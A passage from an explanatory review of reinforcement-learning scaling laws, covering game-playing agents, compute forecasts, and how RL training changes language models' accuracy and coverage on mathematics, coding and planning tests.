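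Intrinsic performance is of limited use for forecasting, because it converts a return that some agent has already reached into compute and cannot be used to predict what return more compute will bring. That prediction requires a measure of performance that happens to vary smoothly with compute, and Hilton and colleagues found such measures for two of their games. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell by about a quarter with each doubling of compute. In Dota 2, a rating based on wins and losses also varied smoothly, although the fit became worse at the highest ratings.

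Larger models also learned from fewer interactions, but this gain has a limit. The fitted law implies that an infinitely wide network would reach the largest StarPilot model's final score with about half the experience. Even that network would need 18 million interactions to average 20 points, around 10,000 times as many as a person. For Dota 2, the team estimated the gap at 100 to 1,000 times. The comparison with people applies only to agents trained from scratch, because a pretrained model should start with an advantage, as people do from years of practice at seeing.

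### Does a longer task cost proportionally more?

The longer a reward is delayed, the harder it is for an agent to tell which action earned it. Hilton and colleagues measured the effect of this difficulty in a deliberately simple setting. The agent sees one handwritten digit at a time, names it, and immediately gets 1 point if it is right. Its answer does not affect which digit comes next.

The team then changed the training algorithm so that it credited each answer with later rewards as well, over a horizon of h steps. Those later rewards have nothing to do with the answer, so they only add noise. The variance of the learning signal comes to roughly

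Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π sets the size of the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the second term is zero, and for large h it grows in proportion to h. Averaging over twice as many examples cancels out twice the variance, so the number of interactions needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

The experimental results were largely consistent with this. For horizons h from 1 to 256, the number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly linear in h, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. A longer horizon mainly shifted the curve relating the best model size to compute, so that each size was the best choice at a larger amount of compute. The curve's exponent also fell from 0.80 to 0.66, but the larger models had not trained for long enough at long horizons, which probably exaggerated the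 drop.

This result bears on Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 forecast of when AI might transform society. The forecast used the human brain as a guide to the necessary model size, and scaling laws as a guide to the compute for training such a model. Cotra assumed that the amount of training data grows in proportion to an "effective horizon length", which also covers how rare and noisy the rewards are. On that assumption, a task with a thousand times the horizon takes a thousand times as much compute to learn.

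In Hilton and colleagues' formula, the number of interactions needed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon only when the horizon is long. Suppose a task takes 1 million interactions plus 10,000 for each step of the horizon. Going from 10 steps to 100 less than doubles the total, from 1.1 million to 2 million. Going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 raises it almost tenfold, from 101 million to about 1 billion. Nobody knows which case realistic tasks are closer to. The digit task also leaves out exploration. A real agent may have to try many long sequences of actions before it earns any reward, so the number of interactions needed could grow faster than the formula implies.

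The forecast is also very sensitive to the exponent for model size. If the exponent is 0.5, training a model a million times larger takes a trillion times as much compute. If it is 0.76, as in Dota 2, it takes about 80 million times as much. We cannot yet tell from measurements on small games which exponent is closer to the true value.

### Elo ratings and power laws

Two-player games have a measure of skill that does not depend on points. The Elo system, familiar from chess, gives each player a rating r. The expected score of player i against player j, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, is

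E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

If a player with Elo rating r has strength γ = 10^(r/400), player i's expected score against player j is γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j), so a player with twice an opponent's strength is expected to score two thirds of the points. If Elo rises by c points with every tenfold increase in compute C, strength is proportional to C^(c/400), which is a power law. Neumann and Gros (2022) pointed out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that some earlier studies had plotted straight lines of Elo against the logarithm of compute without recognising them as power laws.

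*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) covers Hex, a game in which two players place tokens and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games without human examples. In AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses it to look ahead. The network plays better with the search than alone, so it can improve by learning from games that the two together play against themselves.

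Between random and perfect play, Elo rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games. Jones notes that the same odds arise if each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if more compute simply gave an agent more strategies to choose from.

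Jones varied the difficulty of the problem, by changing the size of the Hex board, as well as the size of the model. Each step up in board size, from 3×3 to 9×9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, or by almost 120,000 over the whole range. Fits to the small boards predicted the results on the large ones, and performance showed no sudden jumps. Training compute could also be traded for search during a game. An agent trained with ten times the compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Training for the whole study took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards. Hex has very simple rules, though, and Jones cautioned that the smoothness might be peculiar to it.

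Neumann and Gros tested two more games, Connect Four and Pentago, with over 2,000 agents. They also tried Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, but its exponents are less certain because the agents were still improving. The table includes their estimate for Jones's results.

| Game | Strength against model size | Strength against compute | Best model size against compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | not measured | about 1.3 | not measured |
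| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The last column follows from the two before it. If strength grows as N^0.88 with model size and as C^0.55 with compute, the best N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), and the agents that performed best for their compute budget did lie along that line. Connect Four and Pentago have almost the same exponents, although a player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. In both games the trend continued until the agents were close to perfect play.

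Loss predicted these gains poorly. When Neumann and Gros compared their Connect Four networks with a program that plays perfectly, the networks' error in judging who was winning hardly changed with size, and it fell at first and then rose. A developer who tracked only that error would have concluded that larger networks were no better, although they won far more games.

### When bigger networks play worse

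The largest Oware networks lost to smaller ones, even though a large network can in principle represent any strategy that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros at first suspected that the cause was the way they had fed the board into the network. Two years later, in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a different explanation, based on how often each position occurs.

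In board games, a few positions are extremely common and most are rare, as with words in a language. The common positions in Connect Four are openings, because every game starts from the same empty board. The networks learned positions roughly in order of frequency, and larger networks learned more of the rare ones. One theory of language models explains their scaling laws in the same way. Neumann and Gros supported the connection between position frequency and scaling by varying how randomly the players chose moves, which changed the distribution of positions and the scaling exponent together.

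Oware and Checkers differ because players remove pieces as the game goes on. Many different games therefore end in the same few nearly empty boards, so these endings become very common too. The larger Oware networks judged late positions better and early ones worse. During training, the largest network first improved at openings and then got worse at them, while it kept improving at endings. The improvement at endings doesn't make up for the decline at openings, because AlphaZero's search can work out most endings without the network's help.

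Neumann and Gros suggest that the network can forget how to evaluate openings while retaining endings, because the right evaluation of an opening changes as the players improve, whereas an ending has a fixed outcome. They have not proved this explanation, and leaving late positions out of the training data did not fix the problem. But in RL, the agent's own progress changes both what it sees and what the right answers are, so the cause they propose can arise there in a way it cannot when a model learns from a fixed set of text.

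### Bigger models need richer worlds

An agent's environment may also limit how much it gains from size. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent, AdA, in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. A task might involve combining objects according to hidden rules. The agent gets several tries and remembers the earlier ones, so it can experiment and then use what it finds. On 30 new hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as human players.

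The team varied the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Scores rose with size along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, and the gains were largest when the agent had many tries and on the tasks where it scored worst. A longer memory had a similar effect. However, this comparison gave every model the same number of training steps. When the team accounted for the computation each step required, the largest model was not always the best choice.

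Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion improved the scores of both model sizes the team compared, and the larger model gained more. The team also compared training on two equally large sets of tasks that differed in complexity, and found that simple surroundings can limit what an agent gains from a larger model. This gives some support to critics who say that RL lacks good enough environments. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the team used a program that picked tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which led to much better results.

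DreamerV3, another agent from 2023, shows more general gains from size, although its developers did not fit a scaling law. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agent learns a world model and then practises on sequences of events that the world model generates. With the same settings, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. Hafner and colleagues trained six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on two environments. Each increase in size raised the score and reduced how much interaction the agent needed.

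The pattern does not hold for every task. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025), which presents a rival method, reports that a larger DreamerV3 was better at making a simulated two-legged robot run but worse at making a four-legged one walk.

DreamerV3 also shows how much compute a better method can save. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples or a planned sequence of lessons, and it took nine days on a single GPU. An earlier agent that had learned from recordings of people used 720 GPUs for nine days. The comparison is rough because Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break, but the gap is far too wide to come from that change alone.

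### Trading compute for experience

Most of the agents discussed so far learn in simulators, where experience is easy to collect. Experience is harder to collect with a robot or a slow program, so a developer may prefer to learn more from each interaction. Value-based methods, which learn to estimate the return that each action will lead to, suit this purpose because they can train repeatedly on stored experience. The number of training updates per new interaction is called the updates-to-data ratio. Raising it uses more compute but reduces the amount of data needed.

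Value-based methods had a reputation for erratic behaviour, but Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found a regular trade-off between data and compute. The minimum combinations of the two needed to reach a given level of performance form a smooth curve, and the ratio of training updates to data determines where on the curve a run falls. A researcher who has estimated the curve can predict how much data a run will need from the compute available, or the reverse. The best ratio also changes predictably with the budget, so the team could extrapolate from weak agents to strong ones.

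Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, also studied model size. They found that increasing the batch size, the amount of data used per update, quickly made small models' estimates less accurate but did not harm large models. A developer who tunes the batch size on a small model may therefore choose one that is much too small for a larger model.

Network depth also affects performance. Most of these studies made their networks wider, and RL researchers have generally used only two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) tested up to 1,024 layers in simulated tasks where the agent had to learn to reach given goals without rewards or demonstrations. Performance improved by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task, and the deeper networks learned different kinds of behaviour. A scaling law fitted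 to shallow networks would not have predicted these gains.

### A forecast tested at a hundred times the compute

Few of the earlier studies checked their laws on much larger runs. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), using StarPilot and Craftax, a game of survival and dungeon exploration. They adapted Elo ratings to single-player games. Every agent plays the same 1,024 levels, and on each level the agent with the higher return counts as the winner. The margin does not count, so a large bonus cannot distort the rating.

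Between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. Playing strength therefore grew as compute to the power of 0.60 and 0.56. These exponents are close to the 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago, though a win in StarPilot or Craftax means getting a higher score than another agent, not defeating it in direct play. The optimal computation per frame grew as C^0.44 and C^0.43, where C is total compute, so experience should grow slightly faster than model size. A similar line fitted to return instead of Elo extrapolated poorly in StarPilot and did not fit the existing data in Craftax.

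The table compares the Elo forecasts with the results. At 10¹⁸ operations the team tried several model sizes and took the best, but at 10¹⁹ they could try only the size that their scaling law predicted to be optimal.

| Game | Forecast at 10¹⁸ | Result at 10¹⁸ | Forecast at 10¹⁹ | Result at 10¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 2,043 | 2,088 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

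An error of 80 points changes the expected share of wins by about 11 percentage points, which is respectable for a forecast at a hundred times the compute of the fitted runs. However, both of the longest forecasts were too high. In Craftax, the recommended model gained only 123 points from the last tenfold increase in compute, against the 224 the law implies. Two games are too few to show whether the curve is starting to bend.

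The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. Zheng and colleagues used a standard algorithm and divided their compute well, but they also used 135 billion frames of experience instead of 4 billion. They could not have predicted the 54.0% score from the Elo forecast, because Elo ratings only compare agents with one another and don't measure how much of the game they can complete.

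The smooth trend in Craftax also hides a reversal at small scale. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the agents first learn to fight, which is easy, and then discover that entering the dungeon earns more. While learning to find the entrance, the agents largely stop fighting, so they replace one skill with another and don't need extra capacity. The smaller model has the advantage until the agents start to accumulate skills again, because it sees more of the game for the same compute. Where such a switch occurs depends on the game's rewards and perhaps on the algorithm, so the team doubts that a single scaling law covers all RL environments.

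## How do language models improve with more reinforcement learning?

A language model's score on reasoning problems usually rises more evenly than a game-playing agent's score, which can jump when the agent learns one new skill. This is probably because the language model's score is an average over hundreds of separate problems that the model learns to solve at different times. Researchers can therefore fit a curve directly to the share of problems solved and use the early part of a training run to predict the rest. The best of these forecasts have stayed accurate at up to two or three times the compute of the fitted data, but the fitted curves are poor at predicting the score at which improvement will stop.

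### One round of training

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the first large study of such curves, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to solve mathematics problems. In each round, the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems, 768 in all. An answer can contain up to about 12,000 tokens of working and 2,000 tokens of solution. A program checks the final result and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

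The training program then computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is (4 − 12)/16 = −0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 1.875, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

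Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so when the program updates the parameters to favour the above-average answers, it also reinforces any mistaken steps in them. The updated model then attempts the next 48 problems. The most common algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) because it compares answers within a group.

Generating answers takes most of the compute. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers and 16 updated the model's parameters. To measure progress, the team set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection. Every 100 rounds, the model answered each of these problems 16 times. The pass rate is the share of those answers that are correct.

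### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate R rises with RL compute C according to

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour. R₀ is the pass rate before RL begins, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows, so A − R₀ is the most that RL can add. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, since the denominator is then 2. A larger exponent B makes the rise steeper. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times if B is 1 and 9 times if B is 2.

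The table applies the formula to two invented methods. Both start from a pass rate of 0.30 and have B = 2, but the second has a higher ceiling and takes four times as long to get halfway from 0.30 to its ceiling.

| GPU-hours | First method (A = 0.60, C_mid = 2,500) | Second method (A = 0.65, C_mid = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 2,500 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
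| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 40,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 80,000 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

A researcher who stopped at 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the first method, which is far ahead at that point, but the second overtakes it at about 24,000 hours. The best method in a small experiment can therefore be worse in a large one, which is the main practical reason for fitting the curve. A good fit can show which method has the higher ceiling before anyone does the long run.

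### Why not a power law?

Pretraining loss falls towards a floor, and a power law plus a constant describes the fall well. A pass rate has limits on both sides, because it starts at R₀ and cannot exceed 1. One could still give it a power law with a ceiling:

R(C) = A − D/C^B

When C is much larger than C_mid, the saturating curve reduces to this form, with D = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B. The failure rate, 1 − R, is then a constant, 1 − A, plus a power law, like the pretraining loss. The two formulas differ at the start of training. As C shrinks, the power law falls below zero, which is impossible for a pass rate, while the saturating curve flattens out at R₀.

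Researchers have to discard the early part of a run to use the power law, and RL runs have few measurements. Khatri and colleagues had only about 75 for the fit to their longest run. A power law fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead put it at 0.74. The saturating curve gave 0.645 from both starting points, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

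The saturating curve does not describe the whole run either. The pass rate climbs quickly while the model works through the problems for the first time, so the team usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. This choice hardly mattered for the longest run, but less stable methods often stalled or strayed from the curve early on.

### The run of 100,000 GPU-hours

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The team first compared single design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then removed one component at a time from it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting each curve on the first half of the run and checking it against the second half. With the standard settings, the recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.61. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours with more answers per round. The curve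 fitted on the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run.

This test was less demanding than it sounds. The fitted constants imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about three percentage points, while the team's margin of error for a fitted ceiling is two. The result shows that training stayed stable for a very long time and levelled off about where the team expected, but not that a fit made during the steep part of the curve would have predicted the right ceiling. A second forecast, for a larger model, extrapolated by a somewhat larger factor, from 16,000 to 45,000 hours, and also held.

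The curve only describes runs that stay stable. A version of GRPO that the team tested for comparison broke down after about 6,000 hours. The program cuts off answers that grow too long, and in runs of the standard size, performance usually collapsed once 10 to 15% of answers were being cut off. The formula doesn't predict such a collapse, so the team recommends watching the share of cut-off answers as a warning sign.

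### Ceiling and speed

Some design choices change the performance ceiling, and others mainly change how quickly training approaches it. The table gives the fitted constants for the standard run and for three changes that raised the ceiling.

| Run | A | B | C_mid, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 768 answers per round | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 answers per round | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
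| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

More answers per round and longer answers both behave like the second method in the invented example. With either change, the model takes more than four times as long to reach half its gain, but it ends with a higher pass rate. Runs with fewer answers per round also stopped improving early on separate test problems, while their pass rate on the set-aside problems kept rising.

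The precision of the arithmetic could also affect the ceiling. The GPUs that generate answers and the GPUs that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Because the size of each update depends on the ratio of these two probabilities, small errors can distort the training. Using more precise, 32-bit numbers for the model's last layer on both sets of GPUs raised the fitted ceiling of the team's early baseline from 0.52 to 0.61.

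The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, mattered for a related reason. Several GRPO-style methods stop training on a token once its probability has moved too far since the model wrote the answer. Wolfe explains that this can exclude rare but important words, such as a "wait" where the model detects a mistake. Khatri and colleagues chose a loss function called CISPO, which limits how much such a token counts but never drops it. CISPO raised the ceiling considerably in the baseline.

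Other choices mostly affected how quickly training approached its ceiling. In one arrangement, the GPUs that generate answers never wait for a round to finish, and they switch to the updated parameters even halfway through an answer. Training this way reached a similar ceiling much sooner because fewer GPUs sat idle. Changing how the loss was averaged over answers, how the advantages were scaled, or whether problems that had become too easy were removed also had little effect on the final recipe's ceiling.

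However, a choice that raises the ceiling in one recipe may do little in another. When the team removed either the precision fix or the new loss function from the finished recipe, the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model changed by no more than the margin of error, apparently because the other components compensated. The precision fix did still help the larger model. A developer therefore cannot simply copy a list of the choices that matter.

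### A straight line instead

Several groups have since used a simpler formula, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line passes through the starting score. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announces a new model, reports this pattern on the model's training problems, both for single attempts and for the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on tasks the model had not trained on also rose smoothly.

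The line and the saturating curve are hard to tell apart in the middle of a run. In the invented example, the first method gains 0.09 when compute doubles from 1,250 to 2,500 hours and another 0.09 when it doubles to 5,000, so a straight line would fit those points perfectly. That line would predict a pass rate of 0.63 at 10,000 hours, but the true value is 0.58. A straight line must eventually pass 100%, but it may better describe a run that is still far from its ceiling.

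In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both formulas on the same runs. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 rounds and continued both runs to round 350, by which point each had used nearly twice as much compute. They measured progress on public tests of mathematics, coding and planning, whereas Khatri and colleagues used problems set aside from the training collection.

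Both formulas fitted the first 200 rounds almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on coding began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were reliable over the whole range for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning, and the average over all tests was easier to predict than many individual scores. A developer can therefore expect a good forecast at twice the compute for the kind of problem the model practises, but has less reason to trust one for other skills.

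The fitted ceilings were much less trustworthy. For the mathematics-only model on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the fit put the ceiling at 100% and the halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours, far beyond anything the team had run. For the other model, fitting the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training rounds. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these constants describe the shape of the curve over the measured range but do not establish a long-run limit.

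A fitted ceiling may be wrong even if it is stable under such checks. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) used the saturating curve for a model that learns to prove theorems. Randomly leaving out half the measurements changed the fitted ceiling by only 1.1%. But nobody can observe the true ceiling, so the study uses the fitted one only to supplement the results of long runs.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both formulas work. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a strategy, such as searching through every case or simplifying an equation, and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that earn reward more likely. If the model can't get any better at carrying them out, its score depends only on how often it picks a valid one. They proved that both formulas closely approximate the resulting growth in score over a limited range. The proof covers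 only the simplest case, with a single training problem, but it gives a reason to expect either formula to fit well over a limited range, whether or not it holds beyond that range.

### Bigger models and repeated problems

Khatri and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each run, so their law cannot predict how a model of another size would perform. In their one comparison of model sizes, Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, overtook the final performance of the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute that model used.

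Wolfe describes a broader study by Tan and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They found that the error rate falls as a power law in compute or data. The exponent is larger for bigger models, but it approaches a maximum, so each further increase in size raises it less. Fits to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the results of the 72-billion-parameter model.

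The best model size depends on which resource is scarce. With a fixed number of problems, the larger model always reached a lower error rate. With a fixed amount of compute, the largest model was usually best up to 32 billion parameters, but the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 32-billion one only when compute was plentiful. With less compute, it learned more per round, but not enough to make up for completing fewer rounds. These comparisons count only the resources used for RL and leave out pretraining, which takes more compute for a larger model.

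Good problems with checkable answers are harder to collect than ordinary text, but a model can practise on the same ones many times. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of practice fixed and varied the number of different problems. Using each problem up to about 25 times made little difference, probably because the model writes new answers on each pass. Every set of problems had the same mix of difficulty, so the result may not hold for a small collection that is too easy or too narrow. *Learning from Less* (2026) points out that researchers studying RL scaling have focused much more on compute than on the composition of the data.

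A developer must also decide how many answers to collect for each problem. In another study that Wolfe describes, researchers varied this number from 8 to 2,048 with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number grew with the compute budget and then levelled off, and it was lower for hard problems than for easy ones. Extra answers made the model more reliable on easy problems, and on hard problems they helped it find rare solutions to learn from. Khatri and colleagues had seen almost no effect from changing the number, but they tried only 8 to 32 answers per problem and kept the total number of answers per round fixed. They thought clearer differences might appear with much larger rounds.

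### Tasks with many steps

A model can solve a mathematics problem in one long answer, but an agent has to act, look at the result and act again. Khatri and colleagues left such tasks to future work. The most detailed scaling law for them so far comes from *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, by Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026), who trained 849 agents of four sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The agents learned to use simulated apps, for instance by finding a product in a shop's database and ordering it. They were trained to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, so the law describes imitation learning rather than RL. The team could have used RL, because a program checks whether each task is complete, but running it for every combination of settings would have cost too much.

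They generated 458,752 tasks in 64 apps and varied the mix. Their formula for an agent's score P is

P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂ V) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the other constants come from the fit. V measures variety. It is the number of apps, times the number of different databases per task, times the amount of irrelevant data in each database. T is the number of tasks per app. If ν is 1, the second factor has the same form as Khatri and colleagues' curve, with tasks in place of compute. The first factor is the ceiling. More tasks in the same apps bring an agent closer to its ceiling, but only more variety can raise it.

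The team fitted the formula without the runs that used the most compute, then used it to predict them. These runs went up to 16 times beyond the fitted range. The average error was 0.029, on a scale where 0 is the untrained model's performance and 1 is the best trained model's. A formula based only on the total number of tasks had an average error of 0.171. Variety helped only when there were enough tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks in total, agents did best when all the tasks came from just 8 apps, but with 4,096 or more, using all 64 apps was clearly better.

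The benefit of variety also shrank as the models grew. Szot and colleagues trained agents on two equally large sets of tasks and tested them on AppWorld, a separate test with its own apps. The more varied set raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 38.4% to 45.0%, but raised the 27-billion-parameter agent's only from 73.8% to 74.1%. All the training tasks came from one task-generation system, and the team warns that the law may not hold for tasks from other systems.

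*daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that the first-attempt success rate of agents that fix software bugs rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training steps, for models of both 32 and 72 billion parameters. The larger model's lead grew only slightly, from 3.1 to 3.6 percentage points.

There is less evidence from RL itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on planning trips using tools. Larger models did better under every reward design, but the gain from 3 to 7 billion parameters was 15.8 percentage points under one design and 7.1 under another. Three sizes are too few to fit a scaling law, and the difference in gains suggests that each reward design might need its own.

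An S-shaped curve can also appear without training. *EdgeBench* (2026) had five trained models work on 134 tasks for 12 hours at a time and recorded how their scores improved. In all six families of tasks, the average score followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of working time, with a fitted ceiling and halfway point. The models' parameters did not change, so all the improvement came from what the models learned about each task while attempting it.

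## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities, and what does it cost?

When RL raises a language model's score, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If RL only improves reliability, pretraining limits what RL can achieve, however much compute a developer uses. RL has narrowed the range of problems a model can solve in some experiments and widened it in others, depending on the task, the training data and the base model (the model before RL).

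### One attempt or a thousand

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@N is the share of problems the model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 is its ordinary accuracy, and Pass@N for a large N, often called coverage, indicates how many of the problems it can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts per problem reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt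 (Pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every unit test.

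Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, which suggests it could easily have written them itself, but they checked only two problems. Later evidence from easy problems agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29, each within 64 attempts.

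However, Liu and colleagues (2025), as cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that prolonged RL widened coverage, mainly on tasks where the base model's coverage was low. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), also on prolonged training, reports large accuracy gains for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including 54.8% on logic puzzles, but accuracy gains alone don't show whether coverage widened.

### How reweighting can produce both results

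RL can narrow coverage on one test and widen it on another without teaching the model anything new. Suppose a model picks a strategy for each problem and succeeds whenever it picks the right one. If it picks that strategy with probability p, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In this invented example, RL makes algebra much more common and searching through cases somewhat more common. It almost eliminates drawing diagrams, which rarely earned a reward in training.

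| Strategy the problem needs | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@100 before RL | Pass@100 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Diagram | 5% | 0.01% | 99.4% | 1.0% |
| Case search | 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 86.7% |

The model has three strategies from the start: algebra, diagrams and case search. On a test split equally between algebra and diagram problems, Pass@1 rises from 12.5% to 40%, but Pass@100 falls from 99.7% to 50.5%. When case-search problems replace the diagram problems, both measures rise, Pass@1 from about 10% to 41% and Pass@100 from 54.8% to 93.4%.

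Cheng and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Coverage at N attempts depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in N tries, because a small change in probability determines whether it solves them at all. Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on those problems.

### What RL did to a model's strategies

Cheng and colleagues tested coverage on the 14-billion-parameter model they had trained only on mathematics, collecting 1,024 answers per problem before and after RL.

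| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

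The changes on AIME are limited evidence because each test has only 30 problems. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, provides stronger evidence because coverage rose by 17 problems out of 100.

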